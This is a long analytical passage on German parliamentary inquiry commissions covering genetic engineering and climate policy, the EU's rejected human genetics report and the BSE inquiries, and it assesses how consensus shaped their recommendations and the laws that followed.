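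Establishing the facts before discussing recommendations is sensible, because people who share the same facts may find that they disagree less than they thought. But this order helps only if the dispute is about facts and enough time remains for the recommendations. The commission left its roughly 150 recommendations to the last fifth of its time and had little opportunity to edit them together.

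Questions of value remained difficult. At an early sitting, members had discussed how to respond to public calls for ethics without deciding for or against particular values. Gill finds this absurd, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done it. The final report recommended ethics committees, but only for direct interventions in human beings. Reiter, the Catholic theologian, had raised animals' capacity to suffer, but Gill found nothing about this in the report.

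The livestock recommendation shows the drawback. It contained no objection, even though the staff had found harm to the animals' health. One can accept both the finding and the recommendation by approving of a method while opposing particular uses of it, but then the recommendation needed a condition, and the sentence Gill quotes doesn't include one.

The commission wrote such conditions for crops. Its summary rejected genetic engineering to make plants resistant to herbicides that people considered ecologically or toxicologically questionable. It supported making plants resistant to diseases and pests, so that farmers would need fewer chemicals. A similar text on animals could have supported resistance to disease and rejected higher yields that made the animals ill. Members could have written it without agreeing on the moral status of animals.

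Van den Daele defended this minimum consensus on the grounds that shared proposals had the best chance of getting through parliament. That is a reasonable argument for a body that cannot introduce a bill, because the governing parties control the Bundestag's majority and find it harder to reject a proposal that their own members have signed. The parliamentary committees later adopted most of the recommendations. Gill objects that van den Daele confused an agreement in the commission, which bound nobody, with a decision by parliament. In the first debate on the report, Heinrich Seesing, a Christian Democrat who had sat on the commission, predicted renewed controversy over the safety risks and over whether the laboratory guidelines should have a basis in law.

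The number of adopted recommendations also makes the method look more successful than it was, because a parliament can accept a hundred requests for more research and reject the one restriction that industry opposes. A better test is whether the consensus protected the concessions that had been hardest to obtain. The committees dropped one of these, the release moratorium.

### Whether readers could follow the recommendations

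When members leave out the reasons they disagree on, readers may not see why a recommendation follows from the evidence. Scherm and Witte (1992), two psychologists in Hamburg, tested this on the commission's summary on crops in *Technikfolgenabschätzung und Gentechnologie*. They chose that summary because it was of typical length, discussed both opportunities and risks, and dealt with a subject that probably did not upset people much. It had two short paragraphs of findings and 14 recommendations, with no text connecting the two.

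They interviewed 15 lay readers, eight men and seven women aged 22 to 54, for an average of nearly two hours each. The readers first saw only the findings and wrote their own recommendations, about six per person. They then received the commission's 14 recommendations and sorted them into those that matched their own in content, those that usefully added to their own, and those that did neither.

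| Measure | Average per reader |
|---|---|
| Commission's recommendations with the same content as the reader's own | 3.7 of 14 |
| Commission's recommendations that added to the reader's own | 4.8 of 14 |
| Both together | 8.5 of 14 (61 percent) |
| Reader's own recommendations without a counterpart in the commission's list | 2.5 of 6.1 (41 percent) |

Scherm and Witte had set 85 percent as the standard for a text that readers could follow, and concluded that the summary fell well short. They also noted that someone who tossed a coin for each of the 14 recommendations would accept seven on average, only slightly fewer than the readers did. Most readers agreed with only part of the commission's list.

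The sample is too small to support exact figures. The readers differed greatly, with a standard deviation of 3.9 around the average of 8.5. They were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true average could easily have been two higher or lower, so it might have been no better than a coin flip. A coin flip is also an odd standard, because a reader who understood nothing would not necessarily accept half of the list.

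A more serious problem is that some mismatches do not count against the commission. The commission recommended, for example, supporting European and United Nations initiatives for plant gene banks. The findings did not mention gene banks, and a layperson could hardly have thought of them, but specialists may have had good reasons for the proposal. Some of the wording was also too difficult. Thirteen of the 15 readers did not understand a recommendation to give priority to research that avoided the problems of releasing organisms. The readers also did the matching themselves, just after working out their own ideas, and Scherm and Witte suspect that they wanted to protect their own judgement. No second group read a version with the reasons included, so the study cannot show how much the missing reasons mattered.

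The study still supports the modest conclusion that readers could not reconstruct most of the recommendations from the findings, and that the summary did not give them the reasoning in between. Members of parliament without time for the other 400 pages were in the same position. Scherm and Witte suggest running such a test before a commission finalises its text, which would be cheap and would show which sentences readers do not understand.

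They also wondered whether the report contained so few dissenting texts because of pressure to conform. Interviews with readers cannot show whether this was the reason, but Gill's account of the sittings is consistent with it. He describes a willingness to make almost any concession to reach agreement, which grew as the work went on.

### The Greens' minority opinion

At the commission's second-last sitting in 1986, Heidemarie Dann of the Greens, who had taken over Hickel's seat, presented a minority opinion that contradicted the majority's report on every essential point. Most of the other members were outraged. They had made some concessions to the Greens and felt cheated. They thought the Greens had used a double strategy of influencing the text throughout and then rejecting all of it.

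The anger is understandable. If a minority accepts concessions and still condemns the result, the majority has less reason to offer them next time. Dann's timing made it worse, because by then the others could hardly answer her arguments or change the report to meet some of them.

The Greens had never promised to support the report. They had opposed its terms of reference in 1984, and none of the eight experts represented their position. Their party had since come to reject all genetic engineering. A member can try to make a text less harmful and still think that parliament should reject it, just as an opposition party may amend a bill before voting against it. With one vote in seventeen, the Greens could put a complete alternative before the public only through a minority opinion.

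The Social Democrats dissented more mildly, signing the report but adding a supplementary opinion with their own ideas on research policy. This let them keep their influence on the joint recommendations while showing where they wanted to go further. A supplementary opinion would not have suited the Greens, who disagreed about the starting point.

The form of a dissent affects how useful it is. Readers of the 1980 nuclear report could compare eleven assessments of the same four paths and see which assumption or value each member rejected. The Greens' opinion of 1986 came more than 300 pages into the genetic engineering report and argued from different premises. It showed that the two sides disagreed, but neither side gave legislators much help in working out what evidence might reduce the disagreement. Much of the blame lies with how the commission worked, because it never asked members to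 write down their competing positions early on. If it had done so in 1985, the majority would have had a year to respond to the Greens' position.

### The European Parliament's rejected report

A Bundestag commission can print conflicting opinions because the Bundestag does not have to adopt the commission's report as its own view. The European Parliament, by contrast, must adopt or reject what its temporary committees submit. Its committee on human genetics spent most of 2001 on the ethical, legal, economic and social questions that new genetic techniques raised in medicine. Francesco Fiori, an Italian member of the centre-right group, drafted the report. The most divisive subject was research on human embryos, including cloning embryos to obtain stem cells.

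In November 2001 the full Parliament voted on a large number of amendments, then rejected the amended text as a whole by a wide margin. The text was too permissive for many opponents of embryo research and too restrictive for many of its supporters. Voting on one passage at a time can easily produce a text like this.

| Group | Research on embryos left over from fertility treatment | Creating embryos for research |
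|---|---|---|
| 40 members | Allow | Allow |
| 40 members | Ban | Ban |
| 20 members | Allow | Ban |

Of 100 members, 60 vote to allow research on leftover embryos and 60 vote to ban creating new ones. Each passage has a clear majority, but only 20 members support both. If the other 80 find the passage they oppose unacceptable, the complete text fails by 80 votes to 20.

More evidence would probably not have changed this, because the members disagreed mainly about what people owe an embryo. Fiori's committee could have set out the main positions and their consequences for medicine and research, as the nuclear commission had done with its paths, and asked the Parliament only to take note of them. Such a report would have had a better chance of passing, but the European Commission would not have learned from it which rules the Parliament wanted.

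## Deciding before the science is certain: the climate commissions

In 1987, when the Bundestag set up its first atmosphere commission, scientists could measure carbon dioxide accumulating in the air, but their estimates of how much warming it would cause differed by a factor of three. The members largely agreed that a big change in the climate would be harmful, so they avoided the kind of split over values that sank the European Parliament's report on human genetics. Their difficulty was turning a wide range of forecasts into a numerical target for a government.

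### Warming ranges and the wording of confidence

The commission's interim report, which the Bundestag printed in November 1988, contains two main forecasts. Climatologists expected the air near the ground to warm by 3 °C, plus or minus 1.5, if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. When they also counted methane and the other greenhouse gases, they expected warming of 6 °C, plus or minus 3, during the next century.

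Other chapters give slightly different figures. One applies the range of 3 ± 1.5 °C to all the gases together, and another gives a rise of 2 to 5 °C in 100 years if the trend continued. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because the oceans take decades to warm and the temperature at a given date is therefore lower than the one the climate will eventually reach. But a member of parliament comparing the chapters would have had trouble telling which figure to use.

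The commission stated its confidence more carefully and varied it from question to question. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, foam and refrigerators, destroy ozone and trap heat.

| Question | The commission's answer in 1988 |
|---|---|
| Do CFCs destroy the ozone layer? | Scientists agree that they do |
| Are greenhouse gases warming the earth? | Final proof is lacking, but climatologists agree that this is very probably so |
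| How far will the sea rise in the next century? | Probably by up to 1.5 metres, though 5 metres is possible |
| Will there be more rain? | Probably on average, but many areas will become drier |
| How will the climate of particular regions change? | Beyond a few broad shifts, the models give no reliable results |

The commission also listed the models' main flaws, such as their coarse grids and poor treatment of clouds. It noted that more complex models produced more warming, in some cases over 5 °C, and inferred that the real warming was more likely to exceed the forecasts than fall short of them. This was a weak argument, because complex models can be wrong too. Since about 1990 the earth has warmed by roughly 0.2 °C per decade, which is at the bottom of the forecast range of 2 to 5 °C per century. This is only a rough test of the forecasts, since nobody expected the warming to be even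 and governments have since phased out CFCs.

In the second commission's final report of 1994 (excerpted by German History Intersections), the Christian Democratic chairman Klaus Lippold expected warming of 3 ± 1.5 °C by the end of the 21st century if emissions continued unchecked. He said that scientists internationally no longer questioned this. The central forecast had thus fallen from 6 to 3 °C, while the wording had become firmer. These changes are compatible because scientists can become more certain that warming will happen while expecting less of it.

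The American National Academy of Sciences had already estimated in 1979 that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3 ± 1.5 °C. Fifteen years of research had strengthened the case that warming would happen but had hardly narrowed that range. Some American witnesses suggested in 1991 waiting for a narrower range, which would have meant a long delay for parliaments.

### Precaution as a rule of decision

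The climatologists who advised the first commission warned against waiting for flawless proof of the greenhouse effect, because by the time it arrived it would almost certainly be too late for countermeasures. Lippold made the same argument in 1994. He conceded that nobody could predict exactly the extent, timing or regional consequences of climate change, but wanted immediate action as a precaution and out of responsibility to later generations.

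Precaution here means acting against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. If a government cuts emissions and the warming turns out to be small, the country has spent money on insulation and efficient engines earlier than it needed to. If the government waits and the warming is large, it cannot take the gases back out of the air, where most of them stay for between ten and more than a hundred years. This argument for precaution doesn't depend on knowing whether the warming will be 1.5 or 4.5 °C, but it does require that the danger be plausible, the harm hard to reverse and the countermeasures affordable.

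The commission had seen the alternative fail with ozone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Several Western governments then restricted spray cans, adjusting their measures to how alarming the science was at the time. In the early 1980s the models predicted smaller losses. CFC production, which had fallen, rose again and passed its earlier peak.

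Then researchers discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. In the southern spring of 1987, more than half of the ozone there disappeared, including more than 95 percent of the ozone between 15 and 20 kilometres up. Governments that followed each new best estimate had relaxed at the wrong moment. The commission concluded that unknown mechanisms could cause another surprise like it, and treated the models' errors as a reason for larger cuts.

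### From a tolerable temperature to a reduction target

Precaution does not tell a government how much to do. For that the commission needed a limit, and it considered limits on emissions, on the concentration of each gas and on temperature. It chose temperature, because the climate reacts so slowly that temperatures can go on rising long after emissions start to fall, and because a ceiling for one gas is of little use if the others increase. The reasoning in the interim report ran roughly as follows:

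1. Between ice ages and warm periods, the temperature changed by about 0.01 °C per century on a long average. A rise of 2 to 5 °C in the next century would be 200 to 500 times as fast.
2. Participants at a climate conference in Villach, Austria, in 1987 judged that vegetation could just about adapt to 1 °C per century.
3. Studies of the American maize belt suggested that a warming of 1 °C would cost 8 to 14 percent of the harvest, and a warming of 2 °C 20 to 26 percent.
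4. The German Physical Society and the German Meteorological Society had called for a limit of 1 to 2 °C in the next century, and the commission adopted it.
5. Various experts calculated that the world would have to burn about 80 percent less fossil fuel by 2050 to stay within this limit. A conference in Toronto in June 1988 had recommended cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005 and by at least 50 percent by the middle of the century.
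6. Developing countries needed more energy, so industrial countries would have to cut their emissions by far more than half even to reach the Toronto figure.

For the last step, suppose the world emits 100 units a year and wants to cut that to 50. The industrial countries, with a fifth of the world's people, emit 80 of the 100, the share given in a later Bundestag paper. If they halve their emissions, they emit 40, and the developing countries have to cut theirs from 20 to 10. If the industrial countries cut theirs by 80 percent, they emit 16, which leaves 34 for the developing countries, 70 percent more than they emit now. According to the same paper, the commission found that Germany had to cut its emissions by 80 percent by 2050 just to stop the concentration of carbon dioxide from rising.

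The commission first committed itself to a percentage cut in carbon dioxide emissions in its third report, in autumn 1990, having named no figure in 1988. The report's English edition is Schmidbauer and Hartenstein (1991), *Protecting the Earth*. West Germany was to emit 30 percent less carbon dioxide in 2005 than in 1987, a reduction of about 2 percent a year. This was more than the Toronto conference had asked of the world, but West Germans used three times as much energy per head as the world average.

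Some of the steps are weak. The first compares a long average with a single century, although the commission reported that temperatures had repeatedly jumped by 3 to 5 °C in less than 100 years during the last ice age. The summary measured the limit from the temperature before industrialisation, but another passage treated it as additional warming in the next century. The earth had already warmed by 0.5 to 0.9 °C, so the choice of starting point could use up almost half of a 2 °C allowance. In one place the commission described warming of 1 to 2 °C as just tolerable, and in another it described warming of about 2 °C as probably catastrophic for the world's food supply.

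More research would have removed some of these inconsistencies, but what counts as tolerable is a question of values. Bechmann and Beck (2003), in *Gesellschaft als Kontext für Forschung*, recall the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can put to science but that science cannot answer. The commission would have been clearer if it had called its limit a political judgement informed by science. The limit was still useful because it let researchers calculate which reductions were necessary by when, instead of asking only what might happen if nothing changed.

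### Why the members agreed more easily than on genetic engineering

The commission began with ozone, where it could succeed quickly. Only two German companies made CFCs, and other substances or methods could already replace many of them. German manufacturers had used 26,000 tonnes in spray cans in 1986 and expected to use about 4,000 in 1988. The commission thought it was technically possible to cut all CFC emissions by 95 percent within five years.

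The forecasts also supported a stricter policy than the Montreal Protocol. The models predicted a global ozone loss of between 5 and more than 20 percent by 2025 if emissions kept rising, and of 1.5 to 3.5 percent by 2030, compared with 1965, even if every country obeyed the treaty. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Schutz der Erdatmosphäre* (1990) reprints the interim report together with the parliamentary debate of 9 March 1989 and the government's decision of 30 May 1990 to ban CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers). So the members had seen the government act on ozone loss within 19 months of their first report, before they agreed on a carbon dioxide target.

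They could also rely on scientists whom no German party had chosen. For ozone, more than a hundred researchers in the Ozone Trends Panel had rechecked the long-term ground and satellite measurements. The panel, which NASA had founded with other American agencies and two United Nations bodies, published its results in spring 1988. On climate, scientists at an international meeting in 1985 had agreed that greenhouse gases were behind the warming. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. People often cite the IPCC as a model for international reports on AI. The genetic engineering commission had nothing comparable and had to send its own questions about the release of organisms to ten scientists.

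Another reason was that a percentage target did not specify how to reach it. Supporters of nuclear power could sign a 30 percent target because they expected reactors to help meet it, and opponents could sign it because they expected energy saving to do so. The commission's figures even gave both sides a reason to put energy saving first. In 1987 the world used energy equivalent to 11.2 billion tonnes of coal, and fossil fuels supplied 88 percent of it. The commission expected total use to double by the middle of the next century, even if energy use per head in industrial countries did not rise. If fossil fuel use had to fall by 80 percent in the same period, all other sources together would have to supply about 15 times as much energy as they did in 1987. The commission concluded that even a massive expansion of both renewable and nuclear energy would not be enough.

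The distant deadline probably helped as well. A target for 2005 cost nobody anything in 1990, and at least three elections would take place before anyone could check whether it had been met. The release moratorium on engineered micro-organisms, by contrast, would have stopped particular experiments immediately, and the scientists and companies running them knew they would be affected.

### Where agreement ended: nuclear power

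In the interim report, the commission promised only to examine whether and how far nuclear power could limit the greenhouse effect, and added that nuclear power's effect on the climate could not be the only criterion. Its expert members included Peter Hennicke, who wanted Germany to give up nuclear power, and Hans Michaelis, who supported it. By autumn 1990, according to the Deutscher Bundestag, the commission had run an extensive programme of energy studies. Its third report calculated ways of reducing emissions with and without nuclear power, much as the first nuclear commission had described energy paths ten years earlier.

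Precaution could not settle this dispute, because both keeping and closing reactors carried dangers. People who feared rapid climate change most would want to keep the reactors because they emit little carbon dioxide, while people who feared another Chernobyl would want to close them, even if this made it harder to reduce emissions. A Bundestag paper of 1990 blamed the industrial countries for both overloading the atmosphere and building up enormous nuclear hazards. It proposed that humanity burn at most about a third of its fossil fuel reserves.

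The second commission had to recommend concrete measures, not just a general target, which made the question harder for its members to avoid. Hennicke and Michaelis served again, and the Bundestag list of members from 1992 also includes Alfred Voß, an energy specialist at the University of Stuttgart. Voß had argued that energy policy's own goal, a sufficient and affordable supply, ranked equally with protecting the environment. On this view, the climate target could not override other aims.

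In his preface to the final report, Lippold noted that the Club of Rome, an international group known for its warnings about the limits to growth, considered nuclear power an option given the threat of climate catastrophe, and he called this worth considering. In their 1994 minority opinion, the Social Democrats and the experts close to them rejected nuclear power as an answer to climate change and relied on energy saving and renewable sources instead. Both sides kept the goal of cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

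The dispute continued in the next parliament. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, the environment committee had to consider two competing motions in March 1995. The governing parties had introduced one on the coming climate conference in Berlin and the national reduction programme, and the Social Democrats had introduced one on the final report. The Social Democratic motion's sponsors included Monika Ganseforth and Liesel Hartenstein, who had both served on the first commission.

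### The targets and what happened to emissions

On 13 June 1990 the federal government told a working group of ministries to aim to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent from 1987 levels by 2005, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. The commission did not publish its demand for a 30 percent cut until that autumn, so the government cannot simply have copied the commission's target and lowered it. The commission's hearings and first report may still have influenced the decision. In 1995 the government changed the base year to 1990, which made the target somewhat stricter because emissions were lower in 1990 than in 1987.

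The opposition wanted obligations that parliament could check sooner. In October 1990 the Greens proposed that every building, authority and company under the federal government's influence cut its energy use by at least 3 percent a year until 2005. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion DIE GRÜNEN/Bündnis 90* (1990) would also have required the government to report its progress every year and explain any failures. Over 15 years, cuts of 3 percent a year add up to about 37 percent. The proposal covered only a small part of the country's energy use, but it would have made the government start at once with its own offices. In 1993 the Social Democrats were still asking the government to explain its reduction targets, according to a Deutscher Bundestag committee report.

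Lippold reported that Germany's energy-related emissions had fallen by 15 percent between 1987 and 1993, and concluded that the country could reach a 25 percent cut by 2005. He also acknowledged that most of the fall came from the former East Germany, where many factories and lignite-fired plants closed after reunification. The early fall is therefore weak evidence about the effect of climate policy. East Germany had produced about a third of the two states' carbon dioxide in 1987, so a 45 percent fall there would have cut the total by 15 percent even if emissions in the west had not changed.

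The German Physical Society, whose temperature limit the commission had adopted, later tried to separate the two effects. DPG (2005) found that, without the direct effects of reunification, emissions had fallen steadily by only 0.6 percent a year, about as fast as in Britain, or roughly 9 percent over 15 years. Meeting the target of a 25 percent cut between 1990 and 2005 would have required a fall of almost 2 percent a year. Even with the help of the East German collapse, emissions fell by a little less than a fifth, so Germany missed its target.

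The figure of 0.6 percent is also an inexact measure of the effect of policy, because companies replace old machines with more efficient ones even without a climate target, and a growing economy can hide the effect of measures that work. But these numbers show little sign that the country had reorganised its energy supply to meet a limit of 1 to 2 °C.

### The costs of consensus

Krueck, Borchers and Weingart (1999), in *Climate Research and Climate Policy in Germany*, describe the German approach as consensus-based risk management and see both assets and hazards in it. The main asset was that the reduction target survived a change of government. The large parties had accepted the problem and the target together, so the Social Democrats and Greens kept the goal of 25 percent when they replaced Helmut Kohl's coalition in 1998.

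Members who want to agree may play down doubts, and there is some evidence of this. In 1988 the commission wrote that climatologists agreed that greenhouse gases had caused the warming over the past century. Two years later the IPCC wrote more cautiously that this warming was about as large as natural fluctuations and that scientists would probably need another decade or more to detect the human influence beyond doubt. Later research supported the commission, but in 1988 it had claimed more than the evidence could show.

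It also began its summary by declaring that human interference endangered life on earth, a claim that does not follow from any of its temperature ranges. Politicians repeated such phrases. In *Schutz der Erde* (1991), a motion on the third report, Feige of Alliance 90/The Greens asked the Bundestag to declare that life on earth was under threat.

Still, the commission considered awkward questions. It took advice from the climatologist Hermann Flohn, who submitted a paper whose title asked where the warming signal was, and it published long lists of gaps in the data and faults in the models. None of its nine expert members was a prominent climate sceptic. This spared it the false balance of the American hearings, but it also meant that nobody had the task of attacking the majority's reasoning. A member or adviser with that task might have noticed that the temperature limit had two different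 starting points.

The bigger problem with consensus was political. Bechmann and Beck describe how politicians and researchers together close scientific controversies to make a decision possible. The Bundestag's commissions closed the controversy over whether the danger was serious enough to act on. But their agreement on a percentage made it seem that they had also decided how to act, when the parties still disagreed about nuclear power, energy prices and who should pay. The members had good reason to leave the means open in 1990, since they might otherwise have agreed on nothing. They could have reduced the problem by adding interim targets for the years before 2005 and naming a ministry responsible for each.

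### When officials reassure the public: the BSE inquiries

The British government took nearly the opposite approach to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle in the 1980s. In February 1989 a group of scientists under the zoologist Richard Southwood advised ministers that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras to show that beef was safe.

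On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a new fatal brain disease in young people. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry that summer, which reported in February 1997. The committee blamed the British government, and also criticised the European Commission for putting the beef market ahead of public health and playing down the problem. Its evidence included an official's note of a 1990 meeting that recommended minimising the affair through disinformation. The British agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, refused to appear before the committee. Under threat of a vote of no confidence, the Commission moved its scientific advisers on food out of the departments responsible for farming and industry.

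In Britain, ministers appointed a public inquiry into BSE ("mad cow disease") under the judge Nicholas Phillips, which reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because officials sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote. They were so anxious to prevent an overreaction that they tried to reassure people, and the public felt betrayed when the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to humans.

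Southwood's estimate was defensible on the evidence of 1989, since people had eaten sheep with a similar disease for centuries without apparent harm. The mistake was to repeat it without the warning about what would follow if it was wrong. The Bundestag's commission had kept such a warning, writing that the sea would probably rise by up to 1.5 metres but could rise by 5. In Britain, dropping the warning also weakened the precautions. The government had banned the riskiest cattle organs from human food in November 1989, but presented the ban as an extra safeguard that was hardly necessary. The Phillips inquiry found that, as a result, slaughterhouses and inspectors did not always apply the ban strictly.

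## From report to law

The genetic engineering commission reported in January 1987, and Germany's Genetic Engineering Act took effect on 1 July 1990. Over those three and a half years, ministries, state governments, a court and the chemical industry influenced the law more than the commission's report did.

### A late debate and thirteen committees

The commission made about 150 recommendations by Gill's count. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht des Bundesministers für Jugend, Familie, Frauen und Gesundheit* (1989), the federal government's review of possible laws, counted almost 200, presumably because some had several parts. The newly elected Bundestag debated the recommendations late at night, with ten minutes for each parliamentary group. Kohn, a Free Democrat, regretted that the first parliament to study the subject so intensively was discussing the results without an audience. Catenhusen,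 who had chaired the commission, said an outsider might think members preferred to discuss such questions as late and as briefly as possible.

He was somewhat reassured that the report was referred to thirteen committees, because most members would then have to deal with part of it. But the process was slow, and the Bundestag did not adopt a resolution until 26 October 1989. Gill thinks so many recommendations looked more like a filibuster than an attempt to get something done. He also objects that the list contained no central instrument that would still work after the technology changed. This criticism is mostly fair, since detailed rules about particular uses become outdated faster than a rule about who needs whose permission.

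In July 1987 the research ministry announced that safety research made it possible to handle genetic engineering without danger. A parliamentary question printed by the Bundestag asked how the ministry could know this when the commission had just found that much of the research still had to be done.

### Why industry came to want a law

Germany already had safety guidelines for laboratories. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (1994), the research ministry appointed experts in 1976, who based the guidelines on an American model. The guidelines took effect in 1978 but bound only state institutions. The ministry considered a law that would also cover private companies but dropped the idea in 1981.

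Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. In 1989 the German government explained that this was no longer enough, because officials had no power to check a private laboratory before an accident. Afterwards, a careless company might have to pay damages, but only if the victims could prove who had caused the accident. The idea of compulsory licensing did not come from the commission alone. The cabinet had asked for a study of it in May 1986, seven months before the commission finished.

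The commission wanted to make the rules binding through the existing law on epidemics, without a separate act. The chemical industry's association, the main research funder and the Central Commission for Biological Safety (ZKBS), a panel that classified experiments by risk, all criticised the proposal. The funder rejected any interference with scientific freedom, according to *Lernende Politik* (Bandelow 1999), a study of how German policy on genetic engineering changed. The ZKBS still opposed a national law in 1988. Inside the commission, the lawyer Erwin Deutsch had argued that expert panels could adapt their rules more easily than a parliament could change a statute.

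Industry changed its mind in several steps:

1. In 1987 the environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed regulating genetic engineering under pollution control law. From September 1988 every commercial plant needed a permit and a public procedure, even if its organisms were harmless.
2. Officials and companies had little experience with such procedures, and residents raised many objections. At first the authorities could not approve a single new plant.
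3. Companies expected strict treatment from the environment agency. Under a separate act, the health ministry would be in charge, and its agency had closer contacts with industry.
4. The government's draft act of 1989 required public hearings only for releases and for production plants in the two highest of four safety levels. Very few plants would ever reach those levels.
5. On 6 November 1989 the highest administrative court in Hesse stopped the chemical company Hoechst from going ahead with a plant that was to make human insulin with engineered bacteria.

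Neighbours had sued over the Hoechst plant. The judges held that work with engineered organisms carried risks nobody could foresee and therefore affected the neighbours' constitutional right to physical integrity. They ruled that this right took priority over the company's freedom to do business until parliament expressly permitted such plants. The federal government called the reasoning misleading, and most legal scholars disagreed with the ruling. But after the ruling, a company that had feared a law could hardly build a plant until parliament passed one.

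The Bundestag held its first reading nine days later. The government had other reasons to hurry. It expected to lose its majority in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, after an election in Lower Saxony, and the European Community was preparing its own directives. Most people were watching the collapse of East Germany. The Bundestag passed the act on 29 March 1990 and the Bundesrat approved it on 11 May.

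### Did the commission shape the Act?

Gill accepts that the safety rules became law, as the commission had recommended, but credits citizens' groups, the Bundesrat and the courts. In his view, the Act followed the Bundestag's resolution only distantly. Bandelow, who interviewed participants in the mid-1990s, also finds that the court, the approaching election and rivalry between ministries explain much of the Act's timing and content. But he gives the commission more credit than Gill does in three respects.

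The commission helped bring about the pollution control rules that put industry under pressure. Gill attributes the rules to an initiative from Hesse in the Bundesrat. Bandelow traces them to Töpfer, who could persuade the cabinet partly because the commission's report had made the public more aware of the risks. Both accounts may be right, since the federal government and the states both had to consent to the change.

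The commission also had an effect in Brussels before it reported. By 1986 German companies could see that binding national rules were likely, so they pressed for European directives that would subject competitors in neighbouring countries to similar rules.

The commission's most important contribution may have been three legislators, Catenhusen, Seesing and Kohn, who for a time knew more about the subject than the ministry's officials did. Seesing and Kohn led the redrafting of the bill. Catenhusen belonged to the opposition, but the governing parties' members respected his knowledge, and he helped obtain stricter requirements in some areas.

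People who helped make a law may overrate their own influence in interviews. Still, Catenhusen's role is hard to explain by the number of votes his party had. Gill compared the texts of the recommendations and the Act, a method that misses what members learned on the commission and used later.

His case is stronger on what happened to the Bundestag's 1989 resolution. The government reported on it in December 1990, and on many points only described what was already happening. Where the Bundestag had asked for restrictions, the government disagreed or said it was still considering them. The ZKBS dismissed requests for stricter safety conditions as unfounded.

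### The five-year moratorium

The commission had asked for five years without releases of engineered micro-organisms, roughly until the start of 1992. This could have an effect only if nobody released such organisms while parliament was still deciding. In August 1987 *Sofortiges Moratorium für die Freisetzung genetisch veränderter Organismen in die Umwelt* (Schmidt-Bott and Ebermann, 1987), a Green motion for an immediate moratorium, asked the Bundestag to stop the government from pre-empting parliament's decision. The research committee did not report on the motion until February 1989, eighteen months later (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung und Technologie*, 1989).

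Much of the scientific dispute was about whether specialists could judge an engineered organism by its parts. *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues, 1993) describes two views. On the "additive" view, an organism's risk is the sum of its components' risks, so a harmless bacterium with a well-understood harmless gene remains harmless. On the "synergistic" view, a gene's effect depends on the other genes around it, so the combination may have properties that neither part had. Someone who holds the additive view can assess each release separately and has little reason for a general pause, while the synergistic view gives a good reason to wait, provided that researchers use the time to study such combinations. The commission had described both positions without choosing between them.

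The German government took a middle position in 1989. It saw no empirical evidence that contained work posed fundamentally new risks, but it admitted that scientists knew much less about releasing genetically modified organisms. Like the ecologists who had advised the commission, it pointed to the effects of newly introduced species. It still ruled out a general ban on genetic engineering as disproportionate and incompatible with scientific freedom, and it wanted case-by-case tests under controlled conditions.

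The governing parties left the moratorium out of the October 1989 resolution. The Social Democrats kept it in their own motion, which lost. They had also wanted a five-year European ban on releasing engineered micro-organisms and other small creatures that nobody could retrieve. Instead, the European directive of April 1990 required a permit for each release. Only Denmark voted against it, because it wanted to keep its national ban.

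Gill suspects that industry and researchers disliked the moratorium mainly as an intrusion on their independence, since by 1991 its five years had almost passed without visible friction. Later figures are consistent with this. Bandelow counts only two releases under the original Act up to 1993, by which time researchers worldwide had carried out 846 with engineered plants. These figures don't show how many micro-organisms researchers would otherwise have released, but they suggest that a demanding permit procedure can slow a technology about as much as a temporary ban.

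Opponents of moratoriums often fear that the bans will become permanent, and Switzerland's experience gives some support to that fear. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically engineered crops commercially, and parliament has repeatedly extended it. A moratorium is easier to end if parliament states at the start what researchers should find out in the meantime.

### Which fears came true

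Germany's first release of genetically modified plants took place in Cologne in 1990, with petunias that carried a maize gene for flower colour. The petunias bloomed in several unexpected colours, a small example of an effect that specialists could not predict from their knowledge of the gene and the plant. Nobody was harmed, and researchers later found that many of the plants had switched the added gene off.

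Gill also mentions what he describes as the first drug scandal involving genetic engineering. The reports he had put the number of deaths in the United States at 24. The product was tryptophan, a dietary supplement that a Japanese company made with engineered bacteria. American authorities later counted about 1,500 cases of illness and at least 37 deaths, and researchers linked most of them to contaminated batches. But the company had changed its bacterial strain and reduced its filtering at about the same time, and nobody has established whether genetic engineering contributed.

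The weakened bacteria used in routine work did not cause the laboratory epidemic that people feared in the 1970s. It is less clear that research on dangerous viruses has been safe, because scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the Covid-19 pandemic. Large reviews, including one by the American National Academies in 2016, have found no good evidence that engineered crops on the market are less safe to eat than conventional ones.

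Some of the most serious problems in farming came from the success of engineered crops. After 1996 American farmers planted herbicide-tolerant crops on a huge scale and sprayed the same weedkiller, glyphosate, year after year. Weeds evolved resistance, and farmers turned to additional chemicals. This supports Weizsäcker's warning about success, although he had predicted a loss of diversity rather than resistant weeds. An engineered grass also escaped from trial fields in Oregon, and traces of experimental rice in the 2006 American harvest cost farmers export sales. The company responsible for the rice later agreed to pay up to $750 million.

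While the commission's members argued over whether to discuss biological weapons, Soviet scientists in a secret weapons programme were already engineering disease-causing bacteria to resist antibiotics.

So the legislators spent most of their time on the laboratory safety rules, which covered the area where the least went wrong. The rules may have prevented accidents, so this does not prove they were unnecessary. But the commission would have had to ask different questions to anticipate what happened in American fields and Soviet laboratories.

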